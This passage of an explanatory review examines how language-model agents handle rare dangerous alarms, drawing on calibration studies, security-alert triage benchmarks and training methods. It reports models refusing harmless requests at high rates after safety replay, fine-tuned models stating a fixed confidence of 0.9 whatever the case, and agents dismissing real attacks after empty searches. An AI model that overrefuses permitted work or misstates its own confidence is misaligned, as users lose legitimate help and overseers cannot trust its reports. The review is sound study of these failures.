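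In the first step of each trial, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and then made a prediction. In the second step, it saw its own prediction and chose to act on it or to escalate. By comparing cases with different stated accuracies, the researchers could estimate how reliable a prediction had to be before the model would act on it.

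The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% the model's implicit threshold. This threshold can exceed 100%. For example, if a model escalated 80% of cases at 60% accuracy and 60% of cases at 90% accuracy, the line would cross 50% at an impossible accuracy of 105%. Such a model escalates most cases even when the hint implies that its prediction is almost certainly right.

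This threshold applies to confidence in a prediction, so a higher one means more escalation. The gas plant agent's threshold is the 99.9996% calculated earlier. A threshold t is optimal when an error costs 1 / (1 − t) times as much as an escalation. The cost ratios in the last column come from this formula.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio at which it would be optimal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
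| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |
| *Gas plant's agent* | *99.9996%* | *250,000* |

Nobody had told the models how serious an error would be, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself, but they show that two models can treat the same evidence very differently. Model size did not consistently predict how readily a model escalated: the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A plant that replaced its model with a newer version could unintentionally change its escalation policy.

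The threshold marks only the point where a model escalates half the time, so even a threshold above 100% doesn't show that a model is safe for a gas plant. A model that escalated 60% of lone alarms roughly at random would still dismiss about 40% of those caused by real leaks. Several models' escalation rates also rose and fell irregularly as accuracy increased, so either their decisions were noisy or something other than accuracy influenced them.

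Results on the fifth dataset suggest that subject matter can greatly affect how often models escalate. Models had to predict whom people would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable crash. The six models tested escalated 68 to 98% of these cases with a hint about accuracy, and 71 to 100% without one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this caution appropriate because such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. But a model that escalates because a case sounds grave may overlook a dangerous one that sounds routine, such as the ten-thousandth alarm from sensor B.

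### How sure the models are without a hint

The researchers also removed the hints to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of loan cases both without a hint and with a hint that it was 85% accurate, the researchers would infer that it estimated its accuracy on loans at about 85%. They would then compare that estimate with its real accuracy.

The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76 to 97%, while their actual average accuracy ranged from 75 to 80%. Four of the eight models were overconfident in at least three-quarters of conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were more often underconfident. The method is indirect, because a model might escalate more or less just because no hint is given, regardless of how accurate it estimates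 itself to be.

GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 percentage points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. A gas agent with similar errors could look well calibrated across the site while being far too confident about one kind of alarm.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that overconfidence has the same effect as lowering the confidence threshold by the same amount. At the gas plant, a lone alarm is false 99.99% of the time, just below the threshold. An agent that overestimated its confidence by one hundredth of a percentage point would therefore dismiss every lone alarm, including the real ones. The errors in this experiment were often thousands of times larger.

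### Stating the costs

In a further test, the researchers told two models that acting on a wrong prediction carried four times the penalty of escalating. Under these penalties, the best policy was to escalate whenever the stated accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched this policy, with and without the penalty information and extra reasoning before the answer.

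| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it could reason before answering and was also told how bad a miss would be. With reasoning alone, its predictions became more accurate but it also escalated less, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. GPT-5-mini benefited from each separately, perhaps because OpenAI does not allow users to switch its reasoning off completely. Telling an agent how bad a miss would be takes little effort, and this experiment gives some reason to do it when the model can reason before answering.

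Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was wrong. The score counts a needless escalation and a wrong decision to act as equally bad, so it doesn't measure whether the remaining mistakes were the more serious kind. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, while the others used 250. All eight models in the study are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may make better use of information about how serious each kind of mistake is.

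### Teaching a model the calculation

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that subtract the accuracy stated in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, then multiply the error rate by the cost ratio. If the result is above 1, escalation has the lower expected cost, so the model should escalate. For example, a stated accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 20 give 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate.

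After this training, the model made the right decision every time in 11 of 12 combinations of task and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It did equally well on the film task, which the researchers had left out of the training data, so it had learned a procedure that it could apply to new subjects.

The procedure needs a reliable probability. When the researchers removed the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented the accuracy, usually as a figure between 75 and 85% that was too optimistic. At very low or very high cost ratios, this often didn't change the decision. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the invented figures tended to fall on the wrong side, and the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time.

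The training and tests covered cost ratios from 2 to 50, and the gas plant's ratio of 250,000 is 5,000 times the highest of these. The same multiplication works at any ratio, but at this one the probabilities have to be far more precise. If the agent invented an accuracy of 80%, it would get 0.2 × 250,000 = 50,000 and escalate everything. If it rounded its confidence to 100%, it would get zero and dismiss everything. To treat the plant's alarms correctly, it would have to distinguish 99.99% confidence that a lone alarm is false from 99.9999% confidence during welding. The plant could state those figures in the agent's instructions, but it would first need good evidence for them, which takes a long time to gather from a record of false alarms.

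The experiment also leaves out the feedback that might reduce an agent's caution. Each case was a separate conversation with no earlier replies from an operator, and the outcomes were not rare. For instance, the researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of approved and rejected loans. Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of feedback by measuring a model's threshold before and after a long run of "false alarm" replies.

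### Changing the standard by example

Operators may never state a cost ratio, but they show the agent their standard whenever they label a case as serious or harmless. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning*, tested whether models that process both images and text can infer a standard from such labels. The models classified cases as normal or abnormal under one of two criteria. The strict criterion counted any defect as abnormal, even a light scratch, while the lenient one counted only serious problems, such as a structural crack.

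Before each question, the model saw three labelled examples: a serious problem, a normal case and a minor flaw. The images were the same under both criteria, and only the label on the minor flaw changed. The benchmark has 3,580 items drawn from factory inspection, medical scans and surveillance video. In about half of the test items, the right answer depends on the criterion.

The researchers counted such a borderline item as correct only if the model answered correctly under both criteria. They tested seven models in three domains, and 19 of the 21 scores were below 20%. The highest was 29.7%, for GPT-4o on factory products. Most scores were below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer, which suggests that the models often gave the same answer whatever the examples showed. Yang and colleagues call this a rigid boundary bias.

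The factory images give the clearest evidence of it. On factory items where the criterion didn't change the correct answer, GPT-4o was right under both criteria 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, so they could usually recognise a defect. On medical scans, no model exceeded 61% on such items, and some of the failures there probably came from trouble reading the scans.

One relabelled scratch is also weak evidence of a new policy, so a model might reasonably need more examples before adapting. With more examples, GPT-4o's score on borderline factory items rose from 29.7% to 59.3%, but the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, rose only from 13.8% to 18.1%. Describing the examples in words instead of showing them did not help the models adapt.

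A run of "false" labels may do little to make a rigid model less cautious, which is useful in alarm triage. But the model may be just as slow to respond when an operator starts labelling a previously harmless pattern as dangerous. The agents in *The Memory Trap* had the opposite problem, because a casual permission changed their behaviour in high-stakes tasks. That permission was given in plain language, while the models here had to infer a standard from labelled images, so a plant cannot assume that a model that ignores one kind of feedback will ignore the other.

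Yang and colleagues reduced the rigidity by training models on each question twice, with different example labels and a different correct answer each time. A model that always gave the same answer would be wrong half the time. After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on borderline factory items rose from 13.8% to 68.3%. A version trained only on factory images also improved on borderline medical scans, from 8.5% to 57.1%, but reached only 14.8% on video.

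One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, became more flexible but did worse on clear cases. Its score on borderline factory items rose from 11.2% to 69.4%, but its score on items with the same answer under both criteria fell from 83.0% to 69.2%. Those items include serious defects and flawless products. A plant that trained its agent to follow operators' changing standards would therefore need to check that the agent still recognised an obvious leak.

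## Security alert triage by language models

The measured case closest to the gas plant comes from computer security. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks, may receive thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. Some centres now use language models to help decide which alerts an analyst should examine, and researchers can replay known attacks to count how many the models dismiss.

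Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The center's team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% of alerts, or 1 in 10,000, were associated with a successful attack, the same share as for a lone gas alarm. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched suspicious activity that had a legitimate explanation, much like the plant's nuisance alarms.

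Analysts rarely look closely at alerts an agent has dismissed. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), analysts sorted suspicious emails with or without an agent's verdicts. Those who saw the verdicts stayed just as diligent about emails the agent called malicious, but when it called an email harmless, they agreed with it much more often than the control group did. The study supports closing emails the agent calls harmless without showing them to anyone. This saves time but removes most of the feedback on malicious emails the agent misses.

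*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant for analysts who still close each case themselves and are responsible for the decision. *CORTEX* (2025) mentions a system called AACT that imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts automatically. But past decisions may offer little guidance. *SherAgent* (2026) examined 596 alerts from a working centre and found no precedent for more than half of them.

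### Mistaking an empty search for safety

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through real monitoring software. The agent receives one alert, searches the surrounding logs and then escalates or dismisses it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. The researchers tested five common agent designs, all built on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

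| Design | How it decides | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three investigations | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

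Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal. Of those alerts, 211 (18.4%) were part of the attack, close to the 18.0% share in the whole sample. Finding nothing should therefore have barely changed the agent's estimate of how likely an alert was to be part of the attack.

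The gas agent would make this mistake if it searched the second detector's log for the wrong hour, found no entry and concluded that the detector had stayed silent. Real silence from a working detector makes a leak about 99 times less likely, but an empty search of the wrong hour gives no evidence about whether there is a leak. The mistake is also hard to notice, because most dismissals after empty searches were correct, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 nearly all of them would be.

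More searching did not fix the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when all its searches found records, but only 11.9% after two searches found nothing. Four of the five designs also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though only a dismissal ends the investigation.

Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and the number of attack alerts caught fell from 121 to 67.

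The logs usually contained enough evidence to catch the attack, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five designs. A team that ran all five and escalated whenever any of them did would have missed 11.6% of the attack alerts and raised 143 false alarms. MagicSchool's evaluators used the opposite rule, raising a main alert only when every run agreed.

### Demanding more evidence before dismissal

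Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent called AIDA, which splits the work into four roles:

- An investigator chooses the searches and commits to a proposed verdict.
- An ordinary program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
- A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
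- A judge makes the final decision or orders another round of searches.

AIDA's judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, and needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case to dismiss one. Under its instructions, a missed attack is substantially worse than a needless escalation, and a failure to find related events does not by itself justify dismissal.

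AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other designs. Only 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The investigator seems to account for most of the reduction in the miss rate. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert, so it caught no attacks that the investigator had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone caught 50, the same number as the full system. Adding the other roles reduced false alarms from five to one.

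The investigator's instructions also suited this benchmark. They warned that in scanning attacks the alert itself is often the only evidence, and scanning of a web server accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. They told the investigator to try other searches when the first ones found little. The researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

The benchmark is also easy because two detection rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught more of the attack than AIDA did, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance, but it means the test is weak evidence of how well AIDA would detect attacks that closely resemble normal work. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts of rarer kinds. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, but these cases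 matter most to an agent guarding against a rare catastrophe.

In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among 337 and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only in the original alert, so it found nothing else. The challenger and the judge both accepted this incomplete evidence. A stricter standard for dismissing alerts therefore still depends on someone noticing that a search was too narrow.

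Results also depend on the model. With the same instructions and roles, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1 in the smaller test, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B caught 33 of the 54 attack alerts and Llama 3.1 8B caught 5.

### The same agent at a realistic base rate

Attack alerts made up 18% of ALERT-BENCH, 1,800 times their share in the supercomputing centre's records. The benchmark counts each scan as part of the attack, while the centre's figure covers only attacks that succeeded. Even with these different definitions, the gap between the two shares greatly affects how useful an agent's escalations would be.

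If a centre received 100,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and AIDA made errors at its benchmark rates, it would wrongly escalate 1.2% of the harmless alerts. Analysts would then receive about 1,180 cases a day, fewer than 10 of them real. *SherAgent* reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At that pace, the escalations would take about 200 to 400 hours a day, but the supercomputing centre's whole team has nine members.

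AIDA would still be useful, because an escalated alert would have a 0.8% chance of being real, about 80 times the share among all the original alerts. The centre would need a further check, like the gas plant's second detector, to cut the queue to a size its analysts could handle. It would also need to measure the error rates again on its own mix of alerts, because an agent that works well on web scans may do worse on other alerts.

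### Losing attacks before the model sees them

Other software can also miss an attack before it reaches the language model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, by Jérémy Canale, follows attacks through a chain of software in a simulated company, modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems. The simulation contains 26 types of attack, as well as legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups. Detectors first turn events into signals. Another program combines signals about the same person or machine into an alert with a risk score, and a language model then decides whether an analyst should see it.

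One set of detection rules learned exceptions during a 12-hour warm-up. The software recorded which rules fired on harmless activity, and for which people and machines, then suppressed those combinations afterwards. False alarms fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while recall, the share of attacks detected, fell from 0.69 to 0.60. The reduction in false alarms seems to justify the lower recall.

The average combined very different results for familiar and new attacks. Recall was 0.85 on the 16 attack types that existed when Canale fixed the rules and exceptions, but 0.22 on ten types added later. The exceptions probably explain only part of this gap, since people had also written the rules with the first 16 types in view. A team that tested its rules only on familiar attacks would have greatly overestimated how well they protected it.

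Real security teams also add exceptions, and they seldom remove them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. The study found no sign that maintainers removed exceptions sooner when a rule was the only one covering an attack method.

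Each exception may have been sensible when somebody wrote it. But before removing one, someone has to find out why it exists and whether the reason still holds, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that this is nobody's job. The DuPont operators likewise kept discounting an alarm after the reason for doing so had gone. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied shared public rules, so an individual company may manage its own exceptions better or worse.

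### Discounting a signal because it is common

Canale's simulation also gave less weight to signals that fired often. If a signal has a score of s and its rule fires f times a day, its weight is

w = s / (1 + f/10).

For example, a signal with a score of 0.8 that fires once a day has a weight of 0.73. The software raises an alert on a single signal if its weight is at least 0.5, so this signal is enough by itself. If the same signal fires 300 times a day, its weight falls to 0.03, and it has almost no effect.

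One such signal marked programs that nobody in the company had run before. When few new programs appeared, the system detected 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program. When employees also installed 300 new harmless programs a day, it detected 5% of them. The system gave the malicious programs the same small weight as the harmless ones, although they were as dangerous as before.

Some discount is reasonable because a signal that often fires on harmless activity is weaker evidence of an attack. But the formula ignores how much harm a missed attack would do and treats all new programs alike. Adding a classifier that examined each program's contents, which could help tell them apart, raised recall from 0.05 to 0.93. Recall reached only 0.61 when the harmless programs came from development tools that the classifier had not seen in training.

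### Attacks that the model removed from the queue

In the next experiment, language models reviewed the remaining alerts. They closed about 90% of the false ones, but also many that contained evidence of an attack. A single attack can set off several alerts, so closing one does not always hide the attack. Canale therefore also counted the attacks left with no alert.

| Reviewer | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
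|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

Gemini 4 is among the leading models of late 2026, although Canale ran it at a low reasoning setting. Over the scored day and a half, it dismissed 44 false alarms and 12 real attacks, or fewer than four false alarms per attack. This ratio would improve at a realistic base rate, because there would be far more false alarms to dismiss. If 1 alert in 10,000 were real and the model dismissed the same shares of real and false alerts, it would dismiss about 25,000 false alarms for each real alert. That could be worthwhile for minor intrusions, but a missed gas leak does as much harm as 250,000 needless escalations.

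### Why a larger penalty did not reliably help

In the reinforcement learning experiment described earlier, Canale's reward made closing an alert worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack was below 40%. The small model trained with this reward closed more alerts that were real attacks, especially attacks of unfamiliar types.

A larger penalty should make the model more cautious. If closing an attack costs P points instead of 1, closing pays only when

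p < 1 / (P + 1.5).

A penalty of 5 lowers the threshold from 40% to about 15%. Lowering it to the gas plant's 4 in a million would take a penalty of about 250,000. Yet the penalty of 5 did not reliably reduce misses, partly because of the arithmetic of the training method.

The method generates eight answers to the same alert and measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the group's average. If the alert is an attack, one answer closes it and seven send it to review, then a penalty of 1 gives an average score of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.53, which puts the closure about 2.5 standard deviations below average. With a penalty of 5, the average is −0.19 and the standard deviation is 1.94, so the closure is again about 2.5 standard deviations below average, and training discourages it just as strongly as before. A bigger penalty makes a difference only when a group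 contains at least three different scores.

Canale could not test directly whether the reward caused the extra misses. That would require the model's own estimate of p, but every fine-tuned model stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, copying a fixed value from its training examples. In each run, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers contained the score differences that the method needs.

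One type of attack, the use of emergency access without an emergency, also accounts for 56 of the 83 test alerts on unseen types. After reinforcement learning with the original penalty, the model closed 41 to 55 of these 56. On-call engineers use the same access during real incidents, so the model may have failed mainly on an attack that looks like ordinary work. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about new attacks in general.

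### A fixed policy that limits the model

Canale's recommended design restricts which alerts the model can close. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model reviews the rest and can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. Because these rules are fixed in advance, benign feedback cannot cause the model to close a high-risk alert.

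In three simulated worlds with 209 attacks, the detectors found 127. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts whatever the model decided, so the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The gas plant could not rely on such a backup if a leak set off only one detector.

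The requirement for high confidence gave some protection with Gemini 4. When Canale replayed the same alerts without the policy's limits on closing alerts, the model missed four attacks. The requirement did not help with the small fine-tuned models, because their stated confidence was always 0.9. After one round of supervised training, one of these models missed 15 of the 25 attacks.

Canale generated three new worlds after fixing the design. This time Gemini 4 lost four attacks, including two of types that were absent when Canale tuned the rules. The complete system found 57% of all attacks, compared with 61% in the first three worlds.

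The system had a larger weakness with unfamiliar attacks. In the first three worlds, it detected only 17% of them, compared with 88% of attacks of familiar types. Nearly all of the missed attacks had never produced an alert for the model to review, so the model did not cause most of these misses. A policy that protects high-risk alerts cannot help when the detectors give a new danger a low score or none. It would also fail to protect a lone gas alarm with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real if that alarm never received a high risk score, as might happen. The plant would have to base its cut-off on the harm from missing a real alarm, and Canale's scores could not support that because they rank alerts without giving calibrated probabilities.

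Attackers can also influence a language model's verdict, so its error rate on ordinary alerts may understate the risk.

The simulation favoured the system in some ways. It recorded every layer of the company's activity, and the software could link nearly every event to a person or machine. The company had 200 people and faced about 49 attacks a day. Canale warns that at a realistic attack rate, false alarms would fill the analysts' day. In a separate test, increasing the company's staff and traffic tenfold cut one detection system's recall from 0.62 to 0.32, with false alarms limited to ten a day.

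The detection software did worse on real records. Canale ran it, without a language model, on 58 days of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team had posed as attackers. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, it found the team's activity only once. The records came from a single source, so the software had no other kind of evidence to combine with an unusual login.

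## Training and design methods that preserve sensitivity

Canale's fixed rules protected high-risk alerts regardless of what the language model had learned. Developers can also protect the agent's own judgment by choosing how to combine its probabilities with the consequences of errors, which cases to train it on and which lessons to let it store. Feedback that alarms were false reaches an agent through its context, its written memory and its weights, and most methods guard only some of these routes.

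### Keep the probability and the cost apart

A run of "false" replies can change an agent's probabilities or its threshold, and no one can tell which from its decisions alone. A plant can keep the two separate by having the agent report only a probability, which an ordinary program compares with the threshold C / L. If only the plant's engineers can change the costs, operators' replies can still change the probability but not the threshold.

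Language models do not reliably keep their estimate of an event's probability separate from how bad a mistake would be. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and then gave them the same evidence along with how bad each mistake would be. When the models answered without reasoning first, their stated probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability in the same answer. Fine-tuning reduced both faults. A plant can avoid them by asking for the probability in a prompt that doesn't mention how bad a mistake would be.

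Keeping the probability separate also lets engineers correct it when leaks become more or less common. Let p be the agent's probability for a case, b the base rate in the data it learned from and b′ the new base rate. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the general correction, which for two outcomes is

p′ = p(b′/b) / [p(b′/b) + (1 − p)(1 − b′)/(1 − b)].

When 1 alarm in 10,000 is real, an alarm during welding has a 1 in a million chance of being real. If corrosion makes 1 alarm in 1,000 real, the corrected probability rises to about 10 in a million. This exceeds the threshold of 4 in a million, so the program starts escalating alarms during welding without any retraining. The formula assumes that the frequency of leaks has changed but that leaks and false alarms each look as they did before.

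*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes a method, proposed by Saerens and colleagues (2002), for estimating an unknown new base rate b′ from unlabelled cases. The method corrects the classifier's probabilities using a guess at b′, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. The estimate doesn't depend on which alarms the agent escalated. However, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to find the true base rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated.

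Engineers should set a minimum above zero for b′, based on evidence such as leak records from similar plants. If they took b′ straight from operators' replies, an unbroken run of false alarms would reduce it, and every corrected probability, to zero.

### Acting on the output of typed decision models

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a typed decision model built for this division of labour. It returns a probability for each answer the calling program offers, such as "leak" and "no leak", and writes no text. The company describes these probabilities as calibrated, and researchers began testing that claim within weeks.

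*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) had Jev judge 500 emails, about half of them phishing, and counted a missed attack as 20 times as costly as a false alarm. With those costs, the rule flags any email with more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack. Jev was underconfident and gave nearly every legitimate email a higher chance than that, so the rule flagged 498 of the 500. When Jev set the priority of support tickets, its mistakes cost more than twice as much under the rule as when its top answer was used. The rule saved money for two weaker models whose top answers were often wrong. The gas plant's threshold is about 12,000 times lower than 4.8%, so much smaller errors in the probabilities would matter there.

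Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, so it would return a lone gas alarm's probability of 0.0001 as 0.00. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* that Jev gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4 to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset. Base-rate correction can't raise these zeros because it only rescales probabilities.

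The same researchers tested the method of Saerens and colleagues by changing how common each answer was in five datasets. On hate speech, the method alone reduced Jev's average calibration error only from 27.1 to 25.4 percentage points. When they recalibrated on labelled examples before applying the method, the error fell to 7.1 points. Most of the improvement came from the labelled examples, and a gas plant has very few labelled leaks.

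A threshold that looks right on past data may not hold on new data. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) compared ways to set how confident a model must be to decide alone, when those decisions must meet a target such as 95% accuracy. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on a labelled sample missed it in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a stricter method that requires a statistical margin, met the target in all 190, though it failed some later checks on new items. Under a related rule, a 95% target requires at least 58 checked decisions with no errors, and by the same formula the gas plant's 99.9996% would require about 749,000.

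Good average calibration can hide large errors on one kind of case. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early papers, describes how the model Jev was tested on detecting signs of misaligned behaviour in AI systems. Its calibration error was 4.7 points across all cases but 16.8 on the median benchmark, because its average probability did not match each benchmark's base rate. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), another model rated a security incident one level too low with a confidence of 1.0.

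Fixing the costs in the decision rule also doesn't stop feedback from distorting the probability. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines this risk for a common method of training on people's choices between pairs of outputs. It notes that an error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. If operators' approval pushed the estimate for a lone gas alarm from 100 in a million down to 3, the program would dismiss the alarm even though it applied the costs correctly.

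### Give rare cases more weight in training

Many learning methods aim for accuracy and so behave as if the threshold were 50%. Developers can make such a learner more cautious by changing the mix of cases it trains on. Elkan proved that, to make a learner with threshold p₀ act as if its threshold were p*, they should multiply the number of harmless training cases by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

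When p₀ is 50%, the second factor is 1. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the remaining factor as the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. For the gas plant, that ratio is about 4 in a million. If 1,000 of ten million past alarms were real, the developers would keep all the real ones and only 40 harmless ones.

Discarding most of the false alarms loses nearly everything the agent could learn from the records about harmless patterns such as welding. The developers could instead keep every alarm and copy each real one 250,000 times, but Ling and Sheng report that duplicated cases lead to overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples. In an alternative they describe, developers consider each case once, keep it with a probability proportional to the cost of misclassifying it, and combine models trained on several such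 samples. They treat a shortage of rare examples as a separate problem. If the plant has recorded only three leaks, all in still air, the agent can't learn from them what a leak looks like in wind, however heavily they are weighted.

After resampling, the model's outputs are no longer realistic probabilities. In the sample of 1,040 alarms, 96% are real, so an accurate model would give a lone alarm a 96% chance of being a leak and an alarm during welding about 20%. At the learner's own threshold of 50%, it would correctly escalate the lone alarm and dismiss the welding alarm. But a program that compared that 20% with 4 in a million would escalate the welding alarm too, because it would count the cost of a miss twice.

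Before applying a cost rule, engineers therefore have to undo the resampling with the base-rate correction, setting b to 96% and b′ to 1 in 10,000. This returns the two alarms' probabilities to 100 in a million and 1 in a million. They should then check the result on labelled cases, since the formula can't correct a model's other errors. Elkan doubted that resampling and then correcting was worthwhile, because changing the mix of cases has little effect on some standard classifiers beyond shifting the base rate. Resampling also builds the costs into the weights, so engineers have to retrain the model if either cost changes.

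### Replay dangerous cases

Weighting works only if the training data contain some leaks, and an agent that retrains every month will often have none. Replay mixes stored past cases into each new round of training.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed how agents forget disasters once they have learned to avoid them. In a game they designed, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but dies if it walks over the edge at the top. A standard learning agent soon learned to avoid the edge. Disasters then became rare in its training data, and with further training it went back to walking uphill wherever it stood.

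Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", adds a second network that predicts the chance of a disaster within a set number of steps. It keeps its own permanent store of states that came shortly before disasters, and half of each training batch comes from that store. The main agent then learns from

target = reward + value of the best next action − λ × F(next state),

where F is the predicted chance of disaster and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the hill game, every agent with this addition stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing the main network its past disasters more often, without the second network, did not help. In the video game Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored more points but died about as often as before. In a pole-balancing game, some danger networks raised the alarm only five moves before a fall, too late to recover.

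A gas plant could train a similar danger model on leak records that operators' replies never alter. The game agents could die as often as training required, but the plant would have to simulate leaks or borrow records from other plants. The model's output would also need the base-rate correction, because half the examples in each training batch are dangerous.

More recent tests apply replay to language models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two small models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. They mixed 500 stored examples into each set of 5,000 task examples. The stored examples included 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Supervised replay taught the models the correct responses to these requests, while distillation taught them to keep their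 original output probabilities. The table shows percentages averaged over three task orders.

| | Mistral-7B: harmful requests carried out | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests carried out | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
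| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

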